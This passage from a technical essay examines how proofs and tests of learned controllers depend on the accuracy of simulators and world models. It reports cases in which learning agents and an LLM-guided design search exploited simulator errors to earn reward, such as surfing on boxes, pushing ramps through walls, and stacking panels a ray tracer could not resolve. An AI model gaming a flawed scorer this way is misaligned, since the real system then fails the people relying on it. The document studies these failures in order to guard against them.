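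| Network | Slice width in the proof | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 3 | not verified | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 3 | not verified | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
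| TD3, 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

In total, the car avoided hitting a wall in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 72 of 120 with them uncovered. This criterion for safety was more lenient than the proof's.

The theorem assumes a car whose rays always return the distance to the wall, so the crashes do not contradict it. Ivanov and colleagues found that more than 90% of undeflected rays came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. They attribute the crashes to missing rays, some of which occurred even in the covered corridor. To check this, they removed five rays at random near the corner in simulation. Four networks tested this way were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car, with the surfaces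 uncovered, the same four had 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of 10.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when there are no reflections. The runs support a narrower claim, that the model was fairly accurate in the covered corridor. They don't show that verified networks were safer than unverified ones, since the verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 covered runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. Ten runs are also too few to estimate a single network's crash rate precisely, since a network that was safe in all ten could still have a crash rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

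Networks that were easier to verify were safe more often. With the surfaces uncovered, the seven networks that Verisig could verify in 0.5-centimetre slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs, and the other five in 20 of 50. Ivanov and colleagues explain that a network that needs narrower slices is more sensitive to its inputs. But six of the seven easier networks were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm may account for the difference.

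### A highway model and its simulator

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), the proved model differs from the simulator used to train the networks. The task, a conference challenge, is to drive along a single highway lane without hitting the car ahead. The organisers supplied a written specification and a simulator called highway-env.

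Prebet and colleagues wrote the specification as a hybrid system and proved it safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, for continuous motion and trips of any length. The proof requires the controlled car to be able to stop behind the car ahead:

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car, x′ and v′ are those of the car ahead, and L is a car's length. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the car ahead may brake at up to B. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, L is 5 metres and B is 5 metres per second squared. The cars' positions must then be more than 5 metres apart if b is also 5, and more than 27.5 metres apart if b is 4. The controller may coast or accelerate only if the car can still stop in time after the controller's next decision.

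The simulator differed from this model in five ways:

| | Specification | Simulator | Attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake" command | The car slows down | The command lowers a target speed, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 | Use direct acceleration commands and retrain |
| Car ahead | It may brake hard at any time | It follows a model of traffic congestion and rarely brakes hard | Start an emergency stop with 15% probability in each control round |
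| Controlled car's brakes | They may deliver less than full power | They always deliver full power | Assume full power in the verification too |
| Starting states | Any state from which the car can still stop | Apparently only a small part of these | Take 80% of starting states from the provably safe region |
| Motion | Continuous | Approximate steps | None |

For their first network, Prebet and colleagues fixed only the brake command. They recorded no crashes in 1,000 simulations with the standard traffic model. They then used NCubeV, a verifier that can list every region of inputs where a network breaks the safety condition. It found 14,917 such regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

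The researchers trained a second, smaller network with the next three fixes. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with emergency stops, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in standard traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The two networks' totals are not comparable because the verifier allowed for up to five cars when checking the second network and only two when checking the first. Still, both networks had perfect records in random tests that missed thousands of unsafe situations.

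In 181 of the second network's cases in standard traffic, and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. Prebet and colleagues call these "Euler crashes", after the simulator's method of approximating motion. In its simplest form, Euler's method moves a car through each time step at the speed it had at the start of the step, so a braking car travels too far. The excess is half the distance the car would cover in one step at its initial speed. With ten steps per second, a car braking from 30 metres per second stops 1.5 metres too far along the road, and one braking from 10 metres per second stops 0.5 metres too far. If the faster car is behind, the simulated gap is 1 metre too small. With 100 steps per second, the gap is only 10 centimetres too small. The Euler crashes disappeared with shorter time steps, but almost all the crashes that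 the network caused remained.

The team also ran the first network with a monitor derived from the proof, which replaces an unsafe action with braking, and with a shield, which picks the safe action the network ranks highest. All runs started in the provably safe region. The table gives the average reward and the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a crash.

| Car ahead | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
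|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traffic model | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Emergency stops | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

The proof only partly explains the zero crash counts, because the simulator did not always follow the model. It sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, so the team had to widen the shield's check to keep the shield working. They also dropped most of the checks that the traffic was behaving as modelled, since these would have disabled the shield in most states. As test evidence, 1,000 runs without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

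The study involved no real car, so it cannot show whether the model or the simulator is closer to a real highway. Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct because it followed the written specification, but they acknowledge that in other projects the error may be in the model.

### Learned controllers that exploit simulator errors

The highway networks were unsafe because they rarely encountered danger in the simulator. A learning algorithm can also exploit an error in the simulator to earn reward. Lehman and colleagues (2020) collected such surprises from artificial evolution, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to other kinds of machine learning.

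In a game of hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" over the hiders' walls, because agents in the simulator could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. In another case, from 2018, an agent learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game.

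A clear recent example of an optimizer exploiting discretization comes from design search rather than control. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to propose shapes for solar collectors and a ray tracer to score them. The early designs that scored highest had panels floating in mid-air. After the team required every panel to connect to the ground, the search produced stacks of slivers less than a millimetre apart. The ray tracer could not register such small gaps, so light passed through solid panels and several panels collected the same light. The team had to patch the simulator or the scoring rules each time they discovered a new exploit.

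Simulators can get contact physics wrong by much more than a rounding error. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one fault to a fixed threshold in the physics engine PhysX. The engine calculated that a can overlapped the wall of its basket by about 2 centimetres when the two weren't touching, then removed the overlap in a single 4-millisecond step. In one run this threw the can out at 22 metres per second. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one robot controller's 44 failures involved such an event. The controller was harmed by these errors and didn't exploit them, but they show how large the errors available to a learning algorithm can be. *ConCent* (2026) tries to prevent controllers from exploiting such errors by recording which contacts occur in a real demonstration and training the controller to reproduce only those.

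The time step can affect results even when no controller exploits it. *PhySA* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move smoothly, but the gain in smoothness did not carry over to a second simulator. A test that changed only the time step within one simulator indicated that the time step was a major cause of this failure.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

A simulator's average error is a poor guide to its error on a controller that an algorithm has optimised in it. Suppose 1,000 controllers are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average error is close to zero, but the controller with the highest simulated score is overrated by about 3.2σ on average. With a million controllers, this rises to about 4.9σ, so a longer search finds larger errors in the same simulator.

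Optimization also changes which states a controller visits, so rare simulator errors can matter a lot. Suppose a simulator is correct in 99.9% of states, but in the rest a car can drive through a wall. If driving through the wall shortens the route, the best controller in simulation does it on every lap, and the real car crashes every time.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that improving a simulator's accuracy does not ensure that controllers trained in it will work. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh adjusted copies of it using data from a separate physics model, then trained walking controllers in each copy and tested them in that physics model. All 18 copies predicted the motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them, including the three with the lowest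 one-step error, produced controllers that failed to walk.

Taking a controller already known to walk and running it in each simulator gave a much better ranking. However, this test needs a trusted controller, and all the simulators ranked were copies of one original. Singh does not know why the more accurate copies did worse. In a related experiment, the failed controllers had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the working one, into states where the accuracy figures don't apply. The whole study took place in simulation.

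*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) notes that two walking controllers with similar simulated returns may fall at different rates on hardware.

When a finite model is built from samples, the algorithm that solves the safety game can also favour inputs that appear safe only because the sampling missed their dangerous transitions. An over-approximation avoids this, provided its equations and disturbance limits are right.

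### Simulation-trained controllers that worked on hardware

Many controllers transfer from simulation to hardware. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor drone. They checked each network on random simulated runs and trained it further whenever a run failed. A network passed when they could say with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of runs, which takes about 459 runs without a failure. They then enlarged the region of starting states and repeated the process. Compared with the regions for a linear controller with a mathematical certificate, the final regions were 6 times as large for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

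The networks flew the real quadrotor through its course even with a powerful fan blowing at it, while the certified linear controller failed. That controller's certificate covers a linear model that leaves out the fan and the drone's nonlinear behaviour. The networks had only a statistical guarantee, but it came from a more realistic simulator. Curcio and colleagues deployed only controllers that had passed a check or had a certificate, so the experiment cannot show how unverified networks would have performed.

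The real cart settled much faster when its network was trained with noise. One version of each network was trained with random errors of about 5% in its sensor readings and 1% in its commands. With this version, the cart settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions, compared with 14 to 19 seconds with the version trained without noise. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) used the same noise levels to train networks of at most 7.5 kilobytes, which also worked on the real cart and quadrotor without further training.

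The larger starting region acted as a safety margin. Networks from the first round of training had passed the same statistical check, but on a smaller region. The first-round cart network trained without noise failed to stabilise the system, and neither first-round quadrotor network could finish its course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. Passing the check in one simulator therefore did not guarantee that a network would work even in another simulator.

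Engineers often randomise the simulator, changing masses, friction and other properties from run to run, which makes it harder for a controller to exploit any single error. If a controller's score is an average over 100 simulators with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error falls from σ to σ/10, and the best of 1,000 equally good controllers is overrated by only about 0.32σ. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the simulators share. Ivanov and colleagues varied the starting conditions and added measurement noise when they trained the racing car, but neither resembles a missing ray. They also tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays, but did not succeed.

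Training in randomized simulators also does not guarantee safety on its own. Curcio and colleagues trained four kinds of reinforcement-learning controller this way, and all failed the statistical check, with violation rates between 2.6% and 54%. They warn that randomizing too widely can create situations that no controller can handle, which makes training harder.

*ROVER* (2025) tested a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, with a controller from before a verification process and with one retrained afterwards. Both reached the goal, so a successful run may reveal little about verification. The retrained controller took a smoother path, but it turned more often than in simulation, and the team had halved the robot's speed to fit the test into a small room.

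For robot hands, *ReDex* (2026) randomises object dynamics, controller settings and noise, then uses physical corrections on the real hand to fix the remaining errors. *PGDG* (2026) trained two-armed robots on physically realistic examples and tested them in 40 real trials on each of four tasks. They succeeded more often than robots trained on examples that varied only in position. The PGDG robots most often failed because the object slipped, since the real cardboard gave way under pressure while the simulated object was rigid. Training taught the robots to recover from many slips but did not correct this error in the model.

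## Measuring model error and carrying it into the proof

The rigid simulated cardboard is an error in a model, and more training in the same simulator does not remove it. An engineer who wants a proof can allow for such an error without removing it, by measuring how far the machine departs from its model, adding a disturbance of that size to the model, and proving safety again. If the original model predicts the next state f(x, u), the enlarged model is

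x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ g

where g is a bound on the gap between the model and the machine. On an over-approximating grid, each enclosure grows by g, just as it did for a disturbance in the growth bound.

The system x⁺ = 3x + u shows how large g may be. With the safe band |x| ≤ 0.25 and a grid radius of 0.05, the controller tolerated any disturbance smaller than 0.1 per step. Suppose the real system multiplies the state by 3.2 instead of 3. Inside the band, the two next states differ by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the safety proof still holds. If the real factor is 3.5, the gap can reach 0.125, which is more than the proof allows. The controller is then unsafe, because it sends x = 0.25 to 3.5 × 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.275, outside the band. The disturbance is meant for errors that nobody can predict, since an engineer who knew that the factor was 3.5 would correct the model instead.

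Finding g is the hard part, because the proof requires a bound on the error in every state the machine will visit, and measurements give the error only in the tested states.

### Models that contain every recorded run

One approach is to enlarge the model until it contains everything that the machine has been seen to do. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, defined the kind of conformance that a safety proof needs. Let Reach_t(S, u) be the set of outputs that a system S can have at time t under the input signal u. A model M is reachset conformant to the real system R if

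Reach_t(R, u) ⊆ Reach_t(M, u)

for every input signal and every time. If the model cannot reach an unsafe set, the real system can't either.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for carrying over safety properties. It is necessary because we can define the unsafe set at time t as everything the model cannot reach at that time, which makes the model safe by definition. If that result carries over, the real system must also stay out of the unsafe set, so it can reach only what the model can reach.

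The definition compares sets of outputs at each moment, not whole trajectories. Roehm and colleagues give the example of a real output that follows a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5, starting anywhere in its cycle. In the model, the output starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and stays constant. The model is reachset conformant, so a proof that its output never exceeds 1 also holds for the real system. But the model cannot reproduce any real trajectory, and a proof that its output never changes does not carry over.

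Tests can refute conformance but cannot prove it, because the definition covers infinitely many input signals. In a test, the engineer records a run of the real system, computes an enclosure of the model's reachable set, and draws a ball around each measurement to allow for sensor error. If a ball lies completely outside the enclosure, the system reached a state that the model doesn't allow.

Engineers can also use the condition to fit a model. Ordinary fitting minimises the average error, but the largest error can still be big. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, instead look for the parameters and disturbance limits that make the reachable sets as small as possible while containing every measurement. They can also choose the controller in the same calculation, which is useful because a model with smaller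 errors doesn't always lead to a better controller.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, extend this to nonlinear models and estimate how well the result covers new runs. They keep the engineer's equations and add uncertainty sets of fixed shape to the starting state and the inputs, which include disturbances and sensor noise. An optimisation then finds the smallest scaling factors with which the model covers all the recorded runs. With d scaling factors and n independent runs, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

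1 − d/(n + 1)

This is because at most d runs determine the d factors. A new run falls outside the model only if it would be among the runs that determine the factors computed from all n + 1 runs, and each run is equally likely to be among them.

Lützow and colleagues tested the method on recordings of an industrial robot with six joints. With seven factors and 200 runs, the formula guarantees 96.5% coverage, and the fitted model covered about 98% of new runs. Each run was a half-second window from one of 34 recorded trajectories, and the new runs came from the same 34. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would cover a movement the robot had never made, or one with a heavier load. They state that their guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions.

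### Error bounds that depend on the state

A single bound g must cover the worst state, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere else. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) replace g with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which bounds the error separately for each state and input. They compare simple equations with a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality.

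They sample states on a grid of radius η and run both models for one step from each sample under each input. They then fit a function b(x, u) that is at least as large as the error at every sample. The gap function is

γ(x, u) = b(x, u) + Lη

where L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the error and of b. The term Lη covers the states between samples, like the margin for neural certificates.

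For a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, the largest gap in angular velocity fell from 0.203 to 0.066 to 0.056 as the grid radius shrank from 0.011 to 0.0056 to 0.0022. The last refinement reduced the gap only slightly, partly because a finer grid cannot remove a real disagreement between the two models. Sangeerth and colleagues then built two controllers on finite models. The one that ignored the gap let the simulated pendulum leave its permitted range of angles. The one that accounted for the gap kept the pendulum within that range, but from a smaller set of starting states.

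The team describes its bound as 100% correct, but that is true only if L is correct, and they estimate L from samples. If the error jumps, as it can when a robot touches something, no finite L exists, and the samples may miss the jump. Replacing b with a neural network doesn't avoid the problem. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) warns that training alone gives no guarantee at points outside the data.

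The 2024 method also assumes that the simulator always responds the same way to the same input. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested their earlier controller for a small wheeled robot in a simulator with random effects, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. Their new method repeats each one-step simulation 1,000 times and bounds the error in the average next state. With the new controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

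The reported 95.95% guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the average trajectory. Suppose a robot must drive between two posts but hits the left one in half its runs and the right one in the other half. Its average trajectory passes safely between them, although every run ends in a collision. The proof also applies a standard inequality to each state and input separately, so the stated confidence does not cover all of them at once. Because of these two weaknesses, the clean test runs are better evidence of safety than the percentage.

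A Gaussian process, the statistical model that Goodall and Belardinelli used in their shield, gives another bound of this kind. From measured errors it computes a predicted error μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state. The true error e(x) then satisfies, with high probability,

|e(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

where β is a constant. The engineer adds μ(x) to the model as a correction and treats βσ(x) as the disturbance. In the example with the safe band, the controller tolerates a disturbance of up to 0.1. If β is 3 and σ is 0.01 near the data, the disturbance there is 0.03, and the proof succeeds. Where measurements are sparse and σ is 0.05, the disturbance is 0.15, so the engineer must collect more data or keep the system away.

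Sangeerth and colleagues point out that guarantees of this sort assume a limit on the error function's RKHS norm. This norm measures how rough a function is according to the formula that relates errors in neighbouring states. β depends on this limit, which data cannot establish because the error function could always have a narrow spike between two measurements.

### Statistical bounds and the number of trials

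Statistical methods don't need a Lipschitz constant or a limit on roughness, because they do not try to cover every state. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) run a real robot from N random states with random inputs and record the largest one-step error, Λ. They show that with confidence

1 − (1 − p)^N

the error in a new random trial exceeds Λ with probability at most p. To see this, consider the largest errors, which together occur with probability p. Λ can be too small only if none of the N trials produced one of them, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^N.

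The same formula gives the number of tests needed to support a claim about failures. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the chance of N clean trials at that rate must be at most 5%:

0.999^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Supporting the claim therefore takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the tester plans from the start to allow one failure, the test needs considerably more trials.

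| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 2 days |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 3 weeks |
| below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 57 years |

Trials that test a controller must be repeated for each new controller. Akella and colleagues avoid this by testing the model on hardware and the controllers in simulation. With the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely, 600 trials gave a bound of Λ = 0.198 on the model's combined error in position and heading. With 95% confidence, the error exceeds this bound in at most 0.5% of steps. For a four-legged robot, 100 trials gave a bound that the error exceeds in at most 3% of steps. The team added random disturbances of up to Λ to a simple simulation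 and chose controllers that succeeded there in at least 99% of cases, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded.

The measured gap supports conclusions about a whole run less strongly than these results suggest. A simulated run had up to 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, the chance that at least one step in 200 does is 63%. Showing that this chance is below 1% for any 200 steps would take about 60,000 trials instead of 600. The simulated disturbances were also random, so they partly cancelled out, whereas a real error such as a worn wheel pushes the same way at every step. The hardware runs are separate evidence, but 40 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

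Conformal prediction can avoid adding up steps by scoring whole runs. For example, a run's score can be the factor by which the model's uncertainty sets must grow to contain it. The engineer sets aside m calibration runs and enlarges the sets by the k-th smallest score. A new run lies inside the enlarged sets with probability at least k/(m + 1), because its score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. If the engineer uses the largest of 12 calibration scores, that probability is at least 12/13, or about 92%.

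That figure is an average over possible calibration samples, and coverage from any one small sample can be lower. Lützow and colleagues compared two ways of using 200 runs of a simulated quadrotor, both of which guarantee about 92% coverage on average. Fitting the sets to all 200 runs gave 86% confidence that the model covers more than 90% of new runs. Fitting them to 188 runs and calibrating on the other 12 gave 72% confidence. In 50 repetitions, coverage never fell below 90% with the first method, but fell below 90% in up to 12 repetitions with the second.

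All these percentages depend on the machine meeting the same mix of situations as in the tests. Moving it to a new place can change that mix, as the reflective surfaces did for the racing car, and so can changing its controller. Akella and colleagues drew their test states by sending the robots to random positions, but a controller that cuts close to obstacles may spend most of its time in states that were rare in those tests.

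### Checking the model while the machine runs

VeriPhy's monitors check a corridor robot's sensor readings against its model while it drives. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such checks from a safety proof for a hybrid system. The model is a program α that describes one control cycle, in which the controller chooses an input and the world then moves according to its equations. The proof shows that the system stays safe however often the cycle repeats. The checks come from the same program:

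1. Take the measured values x before a cycle and x⁺ after it.
2. Write a formula which states that some run of α leads from x to x⁺.
3. Simplify the formula by proof until no differential equations remain, only arithmetic that a computer can evaluate immediately.

The main theorem of *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) is that the resulting formula preserves safety. As long as every check passes, the real run is also a run of the model, so the safety proof applies to it.

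If the corridor robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, the distance to the obstacle may shrink by at most 0.1 metres per cycle. A drop from 1.00 to 0.92 metres passes, and a drop to 0.85 fails.

ModelPlex's guarantee after a failed check depends on which check failed. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that the monitors check both the controller's decisions and compliance with the model. If a decision fails its check, the world still follows the model, so the proof covers the fallback, such as stopping, and the guarantee still holds.

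If the motion fails the check, the robot's motion has already departed from the model, and the theorem does not cover what happens next. Stopping may still be the best response, but on an oily floor the robot might slide into the obstacle. Engineers can prove the fallback safe only if they have a bound on the departure. Suppose the robot never covers more than 0.2 metres in a cycle, even when it skids, and always stops within another 0.3 metres. It is then safe if it drives only when the obstacle is at least 0.5 metres away. Both distances are also measured gaps and have to come from one of the earlier methods.

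A strict model also causes false alarms. Sensor noise would make exact checks fail constantly, so the 2018 work extends ModelPlex to partially observed systems. The highway team dropped most of its traffic checks to keep its shield usable. Enlarging the model reduces false alarms but makes safety harder to prove.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over world models

Some researchers want to extend this approach from single machines to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides the proof or a comparable assurance. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and,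 where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

Critics object that no adequate model exists for open environments. Engineers can list what affects a robot in a corridor, but an AI system that gives advice, writes software or runs a business acts on people, who respond in ways that no equation describes. If the model lets people do anything, almost every action might lead to harm and the verifier can prove nothing, but if it restricts them, the proof depends on a guess about human behaviour. The model may also leave something out, like the moon in Smith's missile-warning example. Statistical bounds offer little help, because a powerful new system changes the environment that the samples came from. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors can also enter through memory, planning,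 execution and later updates.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. To prove that a robot stays inside a fence, engineers need to know its top speed and braking distance, but they don't need to predict what the people outside will do. In their aircraft proofs, Cleaveland and colleagues assume a limit on how sharply an intruder can manoeuvre, without predicting what its pilot intends. Proponents can add that people who test systems also assume that the future will resemble the past, usually without writing the assumption down.

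*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to analyse. It cites evidence that the abstraction error of such models can be measured. But Delgrange and colleagues measure the error of their learned finite models only as an average over the states that one policy visits.

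The fence is a good reply when the harm has a physical boundary. It doesn't help with manipulation or bad advice, where engineers have neither a reliable model nor an agreed specification. The proofs described so far all concern environments whose relevant parts someone could list, so the critics have the stronger argument about general-purpose systems.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the proponents' side through a programme that has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 with a plan to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said it had cancelled a competition to develop specialised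 AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

The programme has since moved further from physical machines. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects that combine software with physical systems, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

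ARIA attributes the change to urgency and the speed of AI progress, and does not cite doubts about world models. Still, the change moves the demonstrations to a field where much of the world model is code that a verifier can read exactly. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices for later, but the programme will have less time to test its approach on systems whose physics has to be measured.

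Machine-written proofs strengthen the proponents' case where a usable model already exists, because they take people much less effort. Ammann notes that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI can now do much of that work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program checks the result. Engineers could repeat a proof whenever they retrain a controller or measure a larger gap between the model and the real system, and could try the proof on several rival models.

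Evidence about the world does not get easier to collect as quickly as proofs get easier to produce. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials still takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and no proof would have revealed the reflective surfaces in the racing car's corridor. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and the programme funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and compare incoming observations with the model. A search for hidden assumptions may well find omissions that people would miss, but a search that finds none provides the same kind of evidence as a passed test. The main obstacle in open environments has always been the lack of a model, which easier proofs do not provide.
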